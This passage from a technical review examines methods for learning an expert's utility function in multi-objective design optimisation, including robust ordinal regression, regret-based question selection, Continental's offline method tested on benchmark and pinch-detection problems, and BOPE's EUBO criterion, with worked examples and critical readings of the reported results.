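Another way to narrow the choice is to prefer simple functions. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework*, start from the observation that people who face many criteria attend to only some of them. Their program minimises

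C × (total error) + p × φ + (number of objectives used)

Here φ limits the difference between neighbouring steps of a curve, so a small φ keeps the curves nearly straight. The analyst chooses C and p to balance fit against simplicity. If the answers are consistent, the method can also list every set of objectives that explains them but would no longer do so if any objective were removed. If the additive model is right, the expert must have used every objective that appears in all of these sets.

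An engineer should be more careful about dropping an objective that appears in none of the utility functions that fit the answers. If all the past designs were about equally noisy, a function can explain the comparisons without including noise, even if the expert cares a lot about it. The researchers demonstrate the method on only one example, choosing a green supplier, so it is unclear how much the simpler functions improve predictions.

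### Necessary and possible preferences

Robust ordinal regression identifies what all utility functions compatible with the expert's answers have in common, whereas picking one function hides how much the others differ from it. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (Corrente, Greco and Słowiński, 2012) defines the two kinds of preference the method uses. A preference for a over b is necessary if a is at least as good as b under every compatible function, and possible if this holds under at least one. A linear program tests for necessity by finding the smallest value of U(a) − U(b) across all compatible functions. The preference is necessary if that value isn't negative.

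The same approach can handle uncertain measurements. Corrente and colleagues define a worst and a best version of each design from the range of its possible measurements. If the worst version of a is at least as good as the best version of b under every compatible function, then a is at least as good as b for any measurements within those ranges and any compatible function.

*Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2021) gives an example in which an analyst judges how democratic ten countries are from their scores on five criteria. The analyst compares three pairs of countries, and the curves can have any increasing shape. Of the 45 possible pairs, 16 can be ranked without any judgement because one country dominates the other. The analyst's answers rank three more pairs directly, and the order of another three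 follows from those answers. For instance, the analyst ranks the Philippines above Papua New Guinea, and Taiwan beats the Philippines on every criterion, so Taiwan must also rank above Papua New Guinea. The order of the other 23 pairs remains undetermined.

Half of the ranking is therefore unknown, but only Japan or Taiwan can come first, because Japan ranks above every country except Taiwan under all compatible functions. One more comparison would decide between them. An engineer who needs one good design can likewise ignore disagreements about designs that can't come first.

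### Max-min utility and min-max regret

If several designs could still be best, the engineer needs a rule for choosing among them. Two common rules protect against the worst case:

- **Max-min utility:** choose the design whose lowest utility, over all compatible functions, is highest.
- **Min-max regret:** for each design, find the largest gap between its utility and that of the best available design under the same function, then choose the design for which this gap is smallest.

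Suppose a weighted sum scores three new example designs, separate from the cars: A (0.9, 0.2), B (0.6, 0.6) and C (0.2, 0.9), where higher values are better. The expert has said only that objective 1 matters at least as much as objective 2, so the weight w on objective 1 lies between 0.5 and 1. The utilities are 0.2 + 0.7w for A, 0.6 for B and 0.9 − 0.7w for C. Each utility is linear in w, so each design's lowest utility and largest regret occur at an end of the range.

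| Design | Utility at w = 0.5 | Utility at w = 1 | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Max-min utility picks B, whose worst-case utility is 0.60. Min-max regret picks A, because A is never more than 0.05 worse than the best choice, whereas B can be 0.30 worse. Neither rule picks C, and robust ordinal regression would already have discarded it, since A and B are both at least as good as C for every allowed w.

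Now suppose the expert also prefers the outcome (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.1). Then 0.5 is more than 0.1 + 0.7w, so w is below 0.571. A beats B only if w is above 0.571, so B is now the best design for every remaining weight, and its largest regret is zero. The exact weight is still unknown, but further questions couldn't change the choice.

Both rules compare utilities from different functions, so the functions need a common scale. UTA's normalisation sets one by convention, as rescaling does for posterior samples. Necessary and possible preferences don't need a common scale, because they depend only on how each function orders two designs.

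### Choosing all the questions in advance

One well-chosen comparison settled the example above. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) look for the questions that most improve the final recommendation. They assume a linear utility u·x, where x lists a design's measured attributes and u lists their weights. They allow any weights that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, such as being positive and adding up to 1.

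If the expert prefers x to x′ in question k, the model requires only that

u·x − u·x′ ≥ −ε_k

The allowance ε_k lets the preferred design be slightly worse than the other. All the allowances together may not exceed a budget Γ. If random errors with standard deviation σ affect the utilities, the researchers suggest

Γ = 2σ√K · erf⁻¹(2p − 1)

for K questions and a chosen level of confidence p, where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function. With σ = 0.025, ten questions and 95% confidence, Γ is about 0.18.

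In the offline version, the program chooses all K questions before the expert answers any. Ten questions with two possible answers each have 1,024 patterns of answers. For each pattern, the program finds the recommendation with the best guarantee, and it judges a set of questions by the pattern that leads to the poorest guarantee. With max-min utility, the problem is

max over questions, min over answers, max over designs x, min over weights u, of u·x

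Solving this for all patterns at once is slow, so the program starts with a few. It finds the best questions for those patterns, looks for the pattern under which these questions do worst, adds it, and repeats until no pattern lowers the guarantee. With a constraint that stops the program from considering the same questions in a different order, this method was on average 135 times faster than solving the full problem directly.

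In simulations, the researchers scaled the guaranteed utility so that 0 is the value without any questions and 1 is the value with full knowledge of the weights. Asking one chosen question gave 0.62 on average, five gave 0.72 and ten gave 0.78. The same numbers of random questions gave 0.25, 0.44 and 0.56, so one chosen question raised the guaranteed utility more than ten random ones. Choosing ten questions took about two and a quarter hours, which is acceptable if done before the expert arrives.

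The improvement was smaller for regret. The average worst-case regret was 0.51 with chosen questions and 0.66 with random ones, a reduction of 23%. According to the paper's text, the offline method halves the regret, but its figures show a halving only for the online version, which chooses each question after seeing the previous answer and reduces the regret from 0.77 to 0.38.

The paper also proves that the max-min rule has limited use for choosing questions. If the available outcomes form a convex set, so that any mixture of two outcomes is also available, no questions can raise the guaranteed utility in the worst case. A compromise outcome already achieves the best guarantee, and the expert may give answers that don't improve it. An engineer who can adjust parameters continuously may be close to this situation. The proof doesn't apply to min-max regret, and even under the max-min rule,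 the expert's actual answers may be more helpful than the worst ones.

### Housing policies and hospital beds

Vayanos and colleagues applied the method to homeless services in Los Angeles, where an agency must decide who gets scarce housing. From the records of 22,165 adults, they generated 25 possible policies. Each policy is a small decision tree that sorts people by their survey answers and sets their chances of receiving permanent supportive housing, short-term rental assistance or other services only. The researchers described each policy by 17 attributes: one for how many people would still have housing after a year, two for how simple the tree is, and 14 for fairness between groups defined by race, gender and age.

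The attributes came from real data, but the researchers simulated the policy-makers' answers. In the offline test, one chosen question gave a lower worst-case regret than ten random questions on average. In the online test, seven questions were enough to find the best policy every time when the answers contained no errors. With errors, the recommended policy always ranked sixth or better.

When the program assumed the wrong size of error, the worst-case regret rose by only 0.03 on average in the offline version. But the worst-case rank of the recommended policy fell by 2.4 places, compared with half a place in the online version.

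Real people have tested only the online version. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) asked 193 MTurk workers to compare policies for allocating critical care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each person answered one set of chosen questions and one set of random questions, then picked between the two policies that the program recommended, so the test didn't require knowing anyone's true utility. The chosen questions outperformed the random ones by 21% in recommending policies with higher utility.

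### Caution, wrong answers and computing cost

A set-based method gives an implausible function as much influence as a plausible one. For example, one function that Arcidiacono and colleagues found compatible with the three comparisons assigns 99.9% of the total utility to an increase from 9.17 to 9.58 on a single criterion. Hardly anyone judges countries this way, but max-min utility would still protect against the possibility that the expert does. A posterior with a reasonable prior would give such a function almost no probability, and a limit on the difference between neighbouring steps would exclude it.

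In simulations, Vayanos and colleagues compared the online version of their robust method with several other methods, including one based on Bayesian updating. After ten questions, the average true rank of the recommended design was 4.3 with the robust method and 4.0 with the Bayesian one. In the worst case, the ranks were 13.9 and 19.4, respectively. The robust method therefore protected against bad recommendations but did not improve the typical one, although it had been ahead on both measures after five questions.

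Wrong answers do more harm when the program treats them as facts. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the true weight is 0.9 and the expert chose (0.5, 0.5) by mistake. The program picks B and reports a largest regret of zero, but the expert loses 0.23. With a flat prior and the logistic formula at unit scale, the same answer would lower the average weight only from 0.75 to 0.74, and A would still have the highest average utility.

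An error allowance helps if it is large enough. With an allowance of ε, the answer implies only that w is at most (0.4 + ε)/0.7. B's largest regret is then ε and A's is still 0.05, so min-max regret selects A again once ε exceeds 0.05. But ε must be at least 0.23 to keep the true weight of 0.9 in the set. A budget of 0.18 for ten answers covers errors on close comparisons but not a misread chart, and one such misreading can permanently exclude the true utility.

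The way the program penalises errors also affects accuracy. Zhou, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *On the choice of loss function in preference disaggregation*, studied UTADIS, a variant of UTA in which the expert sorts examples into ordered categories such as "good" and "poor". On university rankings with 20 correctly sorted examples, squaring the errors improved accuracy by 2.4 percentage points over simply adding them up. But when 10% of examples were wrong by two or more categories, squaring lowered accuracy by up to 9.2 points, because a few large errors dominated the fit. Squaring only the small errors kept most of the benefit and avoided most of the harm. A tuned probabilistic model was significantly more accurate than squared errors in 31 of 41 cases and less accurate in one, so dropping probabilities doesn't necessarily make a method more reliable.

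Fitting a function with a linear program of 36 steps takes a fraction of a second, far less than running several Markov chains. Choosing a design, however, can take more computation than with posterior samples, which only require averaging numbers for each design. Finding the largest regrets among 100 evaluated designs may require a linear program for every ordered pair, or 9,900 in total. Linear programming also requires fixed breakpoints, so it can't learn where a bounded curve starts and stops rising. The engineer has to place breakpoints near the likely thresholds or use many short intervals, which leaves more steps for the comparisons to determine.

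## How well the offline method performed in tests

Most of the evidence for learning an expert's utility function once comes from one group of researchers at the car supplier Continental. Khan, Dietrich and Wirth tested their method in 2022 on four simulated problems and one industrial project. Khan, Chakraborty and colleagues published a shorter version in 2025, *Efficient Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Historical Examples*. They repeated the simulations with ten trials instead of five and added a comparison with an interactive method, but left out the industrial project and listed complex real-world problems as future work.

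### Four problems with a hidden utility

To measure the error of a learned utility, the researchers had to know the true one. They therefore wrote a formula for each problem to serve as the expert's true utility, hid it from the learning program, and used it to answer every comparison.

ZDT3 and DTLZ2 are mathematical benchmarks with no physical meaning. ZDT3 has two objectives and a front that breaks into separate pieces. DTLZ2, used here with three objectives, has a front shaped like part of a sphere. The car problem is the side impact case, whose objectives are weight, force and pillar velocity. The water problem concerns a city's storm drainage and has five objectives, all costs. In the formulas below, each f is an objective rescaled from 0 to 1.

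| Problem | Objectives | The simulated expert's utility |
|---|---|---|
| ZDT3 | 2 | 2min(0.5, f₁) × 2min(0.5, f₂) |
| DTLZ2 | 3 | 0.3f₁f₂ + 0.7(2min(0.5, f₃))² |
| Car | 3 | 0.3f₁f₂ + 0.7(2min(0.5, f₃))² |
| Water | 5 | 0.2f₁f₂ + 0.4f₃f₄ + 0.4(2min(0.5, f₅))² |

A sum of bounded curves can't reproduce these formulas exactly. In the car formula, raising f₁ from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.15 to the utility when f₂ is 1 and nothing when f₂ is 0, but a sum of separate curves must add the same amount in both cases. The researchers also count the squared terms as a mismatch. At f₃ = 0.25, halfway to the cut-off, the squared term has a quarter of its full value, whereas a straight slope would reach half. The cut-offs cause no difficulty, since every bounded curve can have a flat part.

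An additive utility, the sum of two suitably curved functions, would rank almost every ZDT3 design correctly, because multiplying two positive factors ranks designs in the same order as adding their logarithms.

As printed, all four formulas assign higher utility to higher objective values. A real engineer would want to reduce the car's weight, the force on the passenger and the five drainage costs. Unless the researchers reversed these objectives first, their simulated experts preferred heavier cars and more expensive drainage. The tests are still valid, because any hidden function can be used to check whether a program recovers it, but they provide no evidence about how engineers trade weight against safety. The researchers chose the coefficients arbitrarily, but checked that these didn't make the best design trivial.

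Khan and colleagues imitated a company with several product variants by fixing the first design parameter at evenly spaced values, one for each past example, and drawing the other parameters at random. The simulated expert then compared every pair of examples, which made 45 pairs for ten examples, 190 for twenty and 1,225 for fifty.

The simulated expert never made a mistake, so these simulations don't test how well the method copes with the inconsistent judgements of real experts. *Humanzentrierte Künstliche Intelligenz* (Wirth, Schmid and Voget, 2022), a chapter on setting product parameters with the help of AI, advises treating even a qualitative judgement as a best estimate, because one person's judgements can shift over time and different people may apply different criteria.

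### Ranking designs the program had never seen

The researchers compared five kinds of surrogate utility:

- **Linear:** a weighted sum of the measurements.
- **Uninformed curves:** bounded curves for which the program has to learn each direction and knows only the general range of each objective.
- **Informed curves:** the same curves, with the directions and the bounds supplied by the expert.
- **Support vector machine:** a flexible function that tries to separate winners from losers by a wide margin.
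- **Gaussian process:** the standard flexible model for preferences.

The last two use a kernel, a formula that gives similar outcomes similar utilities. They received the range of each objective but no directions or cut-offs.

The researchers then used each surrogate to rank 10,000 random designs, and compared each ranking with the true one by Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.88 means the surrogate orders 94% of the nearly 50 million pairs correctly, and a tau of zero means it does no better than chance. The table gives the 2022 results for ten and fifty examples. For the linear utility and the curves, it shows the version that averages the utility over the posterior.

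| Surrogate | ZDT3 (10 / 50) | DTLZ2 (10 / 50) | Car (10 / 50) | Water (10 / 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.71 / 0.82 | 0.08 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.74 |
| Uninformed curves | 0.45 / 0.91 | 0.74 / 0.91 | 0.43 / 0.68 | 0.53 / 0.77 |
| Informed curves | 0.88 / 0.94 | 0.80 / 0.94 | 0.64 / 0.80 | 0.56 / 0.77 |
| Support vector machine | 0.78 / 0.87 | 0.85 / 0.92 | 0.45 / 0.66 | 0.66 / 0.89 |
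| Gaussian process | 0.70 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.42 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.86 |

Expert knowledge made the biggest difference on ZDT3. With ten examples, the informed curves reached 0.88, compared with 0.45 for the uninformed curves and 0.55 for the linear utility. On water, it added only 0.03, which is weak evidence of a benefit with five trials.

Across the four problems, the informed curves averaged 0.72 with ten examples, about the same as the uninformed curves with twenty (0.73). The expert's statements therefore helped about as much as ten extra examples, or 145 extra comparisons. With fifty examples, the informed curves' average advantage fell from 0.18 to less than 0.05, presumably because the comparisons then contained most of what the expert had stated.

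The kernel methods clearly beat the informed curves on water at every sample size. Products carry 60% of the weight in the water formula, and kernel methods can represent them. With fifty examples, the informed curves scored only 0.03 more than a plain weighted sum on water, so the shape of the individual curves hardly mattered. On DTLZ2 with ten examples, the support vector machine also beat the informed curves, 0.85 to 0.80, while the Gaussian process was level with them.

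The support vector machine did well. Averaged over the four problems, it was only about 0.03 behind the informed curves with either ten or fifty examples, even though it was given less information and ran with default settings. An engineer who only wants a ranking, and doesn't need curves to show the expert, could reasonably use it. With ten examples, both kernel methods also did better than the uninformed curves on three of the four problems and about equally well on the car problem. So the bounded curves do well with few examples because of the expert's knowledge, not because of their shape. The tests lack a comparison with a flexible model that is also given the directions, such as a monotonic Gaussian process.

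That knowledge was also better than a real expert's would be, since the directions and bounds came from the hidden formula. On ZDT3, with b = 0, d = 1 and a power of 1, the two informed curves equal the two factors of the true utility, and only the way they are combined is wrong.

Repeating the simulations with ten trials changed each average for ten examples by at most 0.10. Some of the other averages changed more. On the car problem with fifty examples, the average for the uninformed curves rose from 0.68 to 0.86, level with the informed curves. Small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence.

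### When every past example is a good one

It is optimistic to assume that past examples are random, because companies usually store only a product's final parameters, which an engineer has already optimised. To simulate this, the researchers drew 1,000 random designs for each past example and kept the one with the highest true utility. They trained the surrogates on these designs, then tested them on ranking random designs as before.

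With ten examples, the informed curves still performed well on the two mathematical benchmarks. Their tau stayed at 0.88 on ZDT3 and rose from 0.80 to 0.87 on DTLZ2. It fell from 0.56 to 0.42 on the water problem and from 0.64 to 0.06 on the car problem, where a tau of 0.06 means that about 53% of pairs were ordered correctly. The other methods also did poorly on the car problem with ten examples. The Gaussian process had the highest tau, at 0.14, and the linear utility and the uninformed curves both scored slightly below zero.

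A likely explanation for the car result is that most of the winners are good in the same way. The third objective supplies up to 0.7 of the utility, so the best of 1,000 cars will usually be at or near the cut-off for that objective. Comparing two such cars gives almost no information about the third objective, even though it largely determines how ordinary cars rank. This can't fully explain the result, because the simulated expert used the same formula on DTLZ2, where the informed curves showed no loss, so how the objectives vary together must matter too.

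The kernel methods declined most on DTLZ2. The Gaussian process fell from 0.81 to −0.18 with ten examples, which means it put more pairs in the wrong order than in the right one. Without any directions to constrain it, it could slope the wrong way outside the small region that the examples covered.

Adding more biased examples often didn't help. On DTLZ2, the informed curves scored 0.87 with ten biased examples, 0.77 with twenty and 0.79 with fifty. On the car, they scored 0.06, 0.02 and 0.14. Khan and colleagues explain that the extra winners fit the utility more closely to the part of the outcome space they cover, at the expense of the rest. The ten-trial version shows the same weakness on the car, with scores of 0.19, 0.02 and 0.06. On water, the informed curves scored higher in the ten-trial version, with 0.61 instead of 0.43 for fifty biased examples.

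They advise engineers to log every trial, not only the final result. This takes little extra work, since the engineer has already measured the rejected designs. It also gives the expert pairs that differ clearly, which are easier to judge than pairs of near-optimal designs. A company that has kept only its final designs could get some of the same benefit by evaluating a few deliberately mediocre ones, if it has a simulation or a test rig.

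### The designs that the search found

A learned utility can have a high tau over random designs and still have its maximum in the wrong place, so the researchers also ran the optimisation. To simulate a new product variant, they set the first design parameter to a value that none of the past examples had. They then ran Bayesian optimisation for 800 iterations with each surrogate as the target, and calculated the true utility of the design that the surrogate rated highest.

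The upper bound in the table is the highest true utility among 10 million random designs. All surrogates learned from ten examples, and each score is the average over five repetitions.

| Problem | Informed curves | Uninformed curves | Linear | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZDT3 | 1 | 0.426 | 0.355 | 1 |
| DTLZ2 | 0.701 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.703 |
| Car | 0.806 | 0.585 | 0.497 | 0.816 |
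| Water | 0.201 | 0.177 | 0.166 | 0.413 |

The car result is the most persuasive of the four. The informed curves lost only 0.010 of the attainable utility, compared with 0.231 for the uninformed curves and 0.319 for the linear utility.

DTLZ2 hardly separates the methods, because even the linear surrogate came within 0.003 of the bound. Under the formula, a design that passes the cut-off on the third objective earns 0.7 from that objective alone, and the product of the other two seems to have added almost nothing in the tested variant. Any surrogate that pushes the third objective up will therefore score about 0.700, however poorly it models the other two.

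The perfect score on ZDT3 is less impressive than it looks. The true utility is 1 for every design in which both objectives reach the middle of their ranges, so the search only had to reach a region, not a single point. The expert's statements also came close to specifying that region. If each informed curve rises from zero to its maximum exactly between the stated bounds, any positive weights will give the highest score to the designs that pass both cut-offs, and the program could have found a perfect design without any comparisons.

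Khan and colleagues didn't run the obvious control, a search that uses the expert's directions and bounds but no comparisons, so the scores don't show how much of the success came from the comparisons. Comparisons may sometimes contribute very little, as in Astudillo and Frazier's ambulance problem, where they added nothing to a rough rule.

After learning from ten biased examples, the informed curves ranked randomly chosen cars with close to chance accuracy, yet the search still found a car with a true utility of 0.803. With the same examples, the search reached only 0.388 using the uninformed curves and 0.310 using the linear utility. The researchers suggest that the expert's knowledge guides the search into a region of good designs, where the biased examples are accurate enough. The uninformed curves' low score supports the claim about the expert's knowledge, since it shows that the examples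 alone were not enough. The claim that the examples are accurate enough within that region is plausible but untested.

Every method failed on the water problem. The informed curves reached 0.201, less than half of the upper bound. With biased examples, all three surrogates scored 0.208, which suggests that they led the search to similar regions. The researchers conclude that learning this utility probably takes more than ten examples, but they didn't run the search with twenty or fifty. The 2022 search also left out the two kernel methods, which had ranked water designs better.

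Some of the 0.212 gap may come from the optimiser's search rather than from error in the surrogate. The tests did not include an 800-iteration run with the true utility as the target, which would have shown how much the optimiser loses on its own.

### The comparison with preference exploration

According to the abstract of the 2025 version, the method outperforms standard Gaussian processes and Bayesian optimisation with preference exploration (BOPE), the interactive method of Lin and colleagues. In BOPE's usual form, the expert answers questions between batches of experiments. The program chooses each question by predicting which outcomes are attainable and which of those the expert is likely to value most.

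For the new experiments, Khan and colleagues took the optimiser's settings and its rule for choosing designs from the BOPE software, but collected no further answers while the search was running. The rule is the batch form of expected improvement under an uncertain utility. They also ran ordinary expected improvement for comparison, and used a Gaussian process as the competing utility model.

Under these conditions, the informed curves led to better designs than the Gaussian process on all four problems, whether the ten examples were random or biased. This result is useful because a Gaussian process is the default choice in this field. But the test compared an informed model with an uninformed one when neither could get more answers from the expert. It therefore doesn't show that questioning the expert once is as good as questioning them throughout, as BOPE normally does.

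The claim about Gaussian processes also holds for the designs found, but not for all of the rankings. On water, the Gaussian process gave better rankings than the informed curves at every sample size when the examples were random (0.69 against 0.64 for ten examples, and 0.90 against 0.79 for fifty). When the examples were biased, the informed curves gave better rankings at every sample size (0.47 against 0.35 for ten, and 0.61 against 0.41 for fifty).

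The two rules for choosing designs gave similar results with the informed curves, so an engineer can manage without the special acquisition function. Some runs ended above the "upper bound", which is possible because the bound is only the best of 10 million random draws, and a directed search can find designs that random sampling misses.

### Pinch detection in cars

The industrial project is the only test in which the judgements came from people. It concerned the system that stops a powered car window, sunroof or boot lid when a hand or a head is in the way. Wirth, Schmid and Voget describe why such systems are hard to set up. There is no force sensor, so the software has to infer an obstacle from the position of the lid and the behaviour of the motor. The boot must still close in the cold, on a slope or under a load of snow, and if something is in the way, the pinching force should be as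 low as possible.

According to the chapter, experienced engineers often work by feel ("im Gefühl") and run repeated tests on the real system, which takes a lot of time and money.

For this system, which has 15 parameters and 9 outputs, Khan and colleagues learned a utility from 30 past examples and eight expert rules and applied it to seven product variants. For six of the seven, the results matched or beat the experts' own settings on all four quality metrics. Three experts who reviewed the results judged them competitive with manual work.

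The program was at least as good as the expert on all four metrics for six of the seven variants, but fell short on at least one metric for the seventh. That makes 24 to 27 of the 28 individual comparisons. This is encouraging for a utility that the researchers learned from so few examples and then reused across products, but seven variants are a small sample. If every new variant had the same independent chance of success, six successes out of seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to over 99%.

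It is also unclear which part of the method was responsible. The researchers report no results for a simpler surrogate on the same seven variants, and a weighted sum that an engineer had adjusted by hand might have done as well. "Matched or beat" also doesn't specify how often the program was better and how often it was only equal. Wirth and colleagues note that manual settings reflect each engineer's experience and preferences, so their quality as a standard varies from one engineer to the next.

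Matching the expert is still worthwhile if it saves most of the expert's time, but the researchers don't report how many hours were saved. According to the chapter, Continental intends such a system to propose settings that an inexperienced engineer can generally adopt, while an experienced one can look at the alternatives and choose a different setting for a particular car.

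## What is lost by asking the expert only once

Khan and colleagues did not compare one questioning session with several, because their 2025 test against BOPE collected no answers during the search. The best evidence on whether an engineer can do without later questions comes from Lin and colleagues, who developed BOPE.

### What later questions can add

As a search runs, it reveals more about which outcomes are attainable, and the expert can then compare those. Suppose every past car weighed at least 30 units and the search finds that 25 is possible. The archive contains no judgement about how much extra force the expert would accept for such a light car, but a few new comparisons could supply one.

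Some questions only make sense during a search. *ParetoChat* traces interactive methods back to the early 1970s, when decision-makers using STEM were shown a compromise and said which objectives they would relax. In NIMBUS, a later method, the decision-maker says which objectives of the current solution should improve, stay the same or get worse.

Later sessions also let experts correct mistakes or change their minds. In the Delft master's thesis *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, Zeng (2025) points out that a system trained for one fixed preference usually needs complete retraining when that preference changes. In Zeng's method, the user picks a favourite solution in every round, and the program then searches only for solutions that improve on it. A user who changes their mind can go back to an older solution. With simulated users, this search converged faster than non-interactive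 searches when the preference leaned strongly towards one objective. But it sometimes got stuck in a local optimum, so an early answer can also mislead the search.

### What the questions cost the expert

In five pilot studies at Meta, data scientists and engineers took only 7.8 to 12.7 seconds on average to compare two outcomes with four to nine measurements each. Lin and colleagues therefore allow about 15 minutes for 75 comparisons. At the same speed, sorting fifty past designs with 215 comparisons would take 28 to 46 minutes, and judging all 1,225 pairs roughly three to four hours. The pilot participants made mistakes in about 10% of their comparisons.

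Splitting 75 comparisons into three sessions adds no answering time, but the expert has to be available three times, and the next experiments have to wait for the answers. If each batch of experiments runs overnight, five minutes of questions the next morning cause hardly any delay. In a search like Khan and colleagues', with 800 iterations, a question after every evaluation would be intolerable, because at one minute per evaluation the expert would be interrupted every minute for more than 13 hours.

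### How the program chooses a question

If the program had to recommend one outcome now, it would pick the one with the highest expected utility. After the expert answers another question, it might pick a different outcome with a higher expected utility. The value of the question is the average increase over the two possible answers.

Computing this value directly is slow, because the program has to find the best recommendation for each possible answer. Lin and colleagues use a simpler quantity, the expected utility of the best option:

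EUBO(y₁, y₂) = E[max(g(y₁), g(y₂))]

The average covers all the utility functions that are still plausible. If the expert never errs, the pair with the highest EUBO is also the most valuable question. Suppose the program would recommend outcome a after one answer to a question and outcome b after the other. Asking the expert to choose directly between a and b is at least as good, because the expert then gets whichever is better. So the best question is a choice between two possible final recommendations. In the earlier example, P and S were the best menu of two designs because they had the highest EUBO.

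With a Gaussian process, EUBO has an exact formula. If the gap g(y₁) − g(y₂) has mean Δ and standard deviation s, and y₂ has expected utility μ₂, then

EUBO = μ₂ + ΔΦ(Δ/s) + sφ(Δ/s)

where φ is the standard normal density. The table applies it to three invented pairs, assuming that the utilities are independent and the expert makes no mistakes. The last column gives the information in the expert's answer, which is one bit when both answers are equally likely.

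| Pair | Expected utilities | Standard deviations | EUBO | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and fairly good, both uncertain | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.748 | 0.91 bits |
| Two good, one almost certain | 0.70, 0.68 | 0.10, 0.02 | 0.731 | 0.98 bits |
| Two poor | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.313 | 1.00 bit |

Without a question, the program would recommend the outcome with expected utility 0.70. Asking about the first pair raises the expected utility of the recommendation by 0.048, the largest gain among these pairs, because the outcome with the lower expected utility has a fair chance of being the better one. Ranking the pairs by how informative the expert's answer would be gives the opposite order. It puts the two poor outcomes first because the expert's choice between them is the hardest to predict, even though neither is likely to be the final recommendation.

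In earlier work, Dewancker and colleagues judged their questions by how well the learned utility ranked 10,000 random outcomes, because they didn't know in advance which outcomes would be feasible. An engineer who wants to reuse one utility for several products has a similar problem, because questions that concentrate on the best outcomes of the first product may reveal little about the trade-offs in the next.

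To avoid asking about impossible outcomes, Lin and colleagues draw one plausible version of f from the statistical model and choose the pair of designs whose predicted outcomes have the highest EUBO. In their tests, this worked better than choosing outcomes from a box covering the full range of every objective, which includes combinations that no design can achieve, such as the lightest possible car with the lowest possible force.

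Mistakes by the expert weaken the case for EUBO. If the expert perceives each utility with an error of standard deviation λ, Lin and colleagues prove that the value of the chosen question is at most 0.43λ below the value of the best question put to an expert who makes no mistakes. For λ = 0.1 this bound is 0.043, which is nearly the whole value of the best question in the table.

Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, derived a formula for a question's value that allows for the expert's mistakes. They found that EUBO tends to choose two nearly identical options close to the estimated best, where an error-prone expert's answer is almost random. Their formula led to better results than EUBO and two other methods on five of six test functions when mistakes were infrequent. When the simulated expert made no mistakes, EUBO did slightly better on a further test,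 because the new formula assumed errors that didn't occur. The engineer therefore needs a reasonable estimate of how often the expert errs.

### One session of 75 comparisons or three of 25

Lin and colleagues tested whether splitting the questions across several sessions improves the result. In each run, the program first evaluated 16 or 32 designs spread across the design space. In one arrangement, a simulated expert then answered 75 questions in a single session, and the program evaluated three more batches of designs without further questions. In the other, the expert answered 25 questions before each batch. The expert chose the worse outcome 10% of the time, and the researchers repeated each test 30 times.

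For the methods that model outcomes and preferences separately, the best utility found by the end did not differ significantly between one session with the expert and repeated sessions. A method that models preferences over designs directly gained much more from repeated sessions. The expert could only compare designs that had already been evaluated, so a single session gave little information beyond the initial designs, and the method hardly improved after the second batch. With separate models, each batch improves the model of f even when the expert is absent, and the learned utility still applies to the new outcomes.

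Using all 75 answers to guide every batch partly offsets the single session's lack of later information. With three sessions, only 25 answers guide the first of the three batches.

A non-significant difference could still matter in practice. If the runs were independent, 30 repetitions of each arrangement would reliably detect only differences larger than about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The simulated expert also had a fixed utility and couldn't learn from new results, so the experiment leaves out one of the main reasons for asking again. Lin and colleagues assume that the expert returns at the end to choose from all 40 to 80 evaluated designs. They score each run by the true utility of the best design, which the expert might not recognise as the best.

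The result is weaker evidence for learning from a fixed archive, because the single session followed a first round of experiments on the same product and the program chose each question based on earlier answers. A ranking of past designs has neither advantage. In Vayanos and colleagues' simulations, choosing each question after seeing the previous answer reduced regret much more than choosing them all in advance. An engineer can come closer to these conditions by evaluating a few dozen designs of the new product and then holding one interactive session, which still leaves the expert free during the main search.

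### One message is less than one session

Later exchanges made a large difference in a test reported in *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026). The task was to choose one of three start times for each of ten San Francisco schools, which allows 59,049 schedules. Language models played parents, principals and other stakeholders, each with a hidden utility function, and described these stakeholders' preferences to an optimisation program in ordinary language. The simulated stakeholders got their best possible schedule in 65% of conversations, but in only 17% of cases after a single exchange, even when the first message was meant to cover everything relevant.

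This doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues' result, because a session of 75 comparisons is much more than a single message. Computing a school schedule is quick, so the conversation could take place in one meeting. When each evaluation takes seconds, an engineer can run a fully interactive search without calling the expert back, so the choice between one session and several only matters when the experiments are slow.

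### Starting with knowledge from elsewhere

Several methods reduce the number of questions without relying entirely on an old archive. *Interactive Hyperparameter Optimization in Multi-Objective Problems via Preference Learning* (Giovanelli, Tornede and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to tune the settings of machine-learning algorithms that return a range of models, for example from accurate ones that use a lot of power to less accurate ones that use little. The program first tries a few random settings and asks the user to compare whole Pareto fronts from them, two at a time. It learns a utility for fronts from the answers, then tunes the settings without the user.

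The usual alternative is to score each front with a standard formula, such as the volume of outcomes it dominates. The learned utility led to substantially better fronts than a badly chosen formula, and to fronts about as good as those from a well-chosen one. Its main benefit is therefore protection against choosing a bad formula. The user still has to pick a model from the final front, so the method postpones part of the judgement.

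Other people's preferences can also provide a starting point. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2025) presents Meta-PO, a method for adjusting the look of images. It stores a preference model for each earlier user and gives more influence to those that agree with the new user's choices. The earlier models lose influence as the new user makes more choices.

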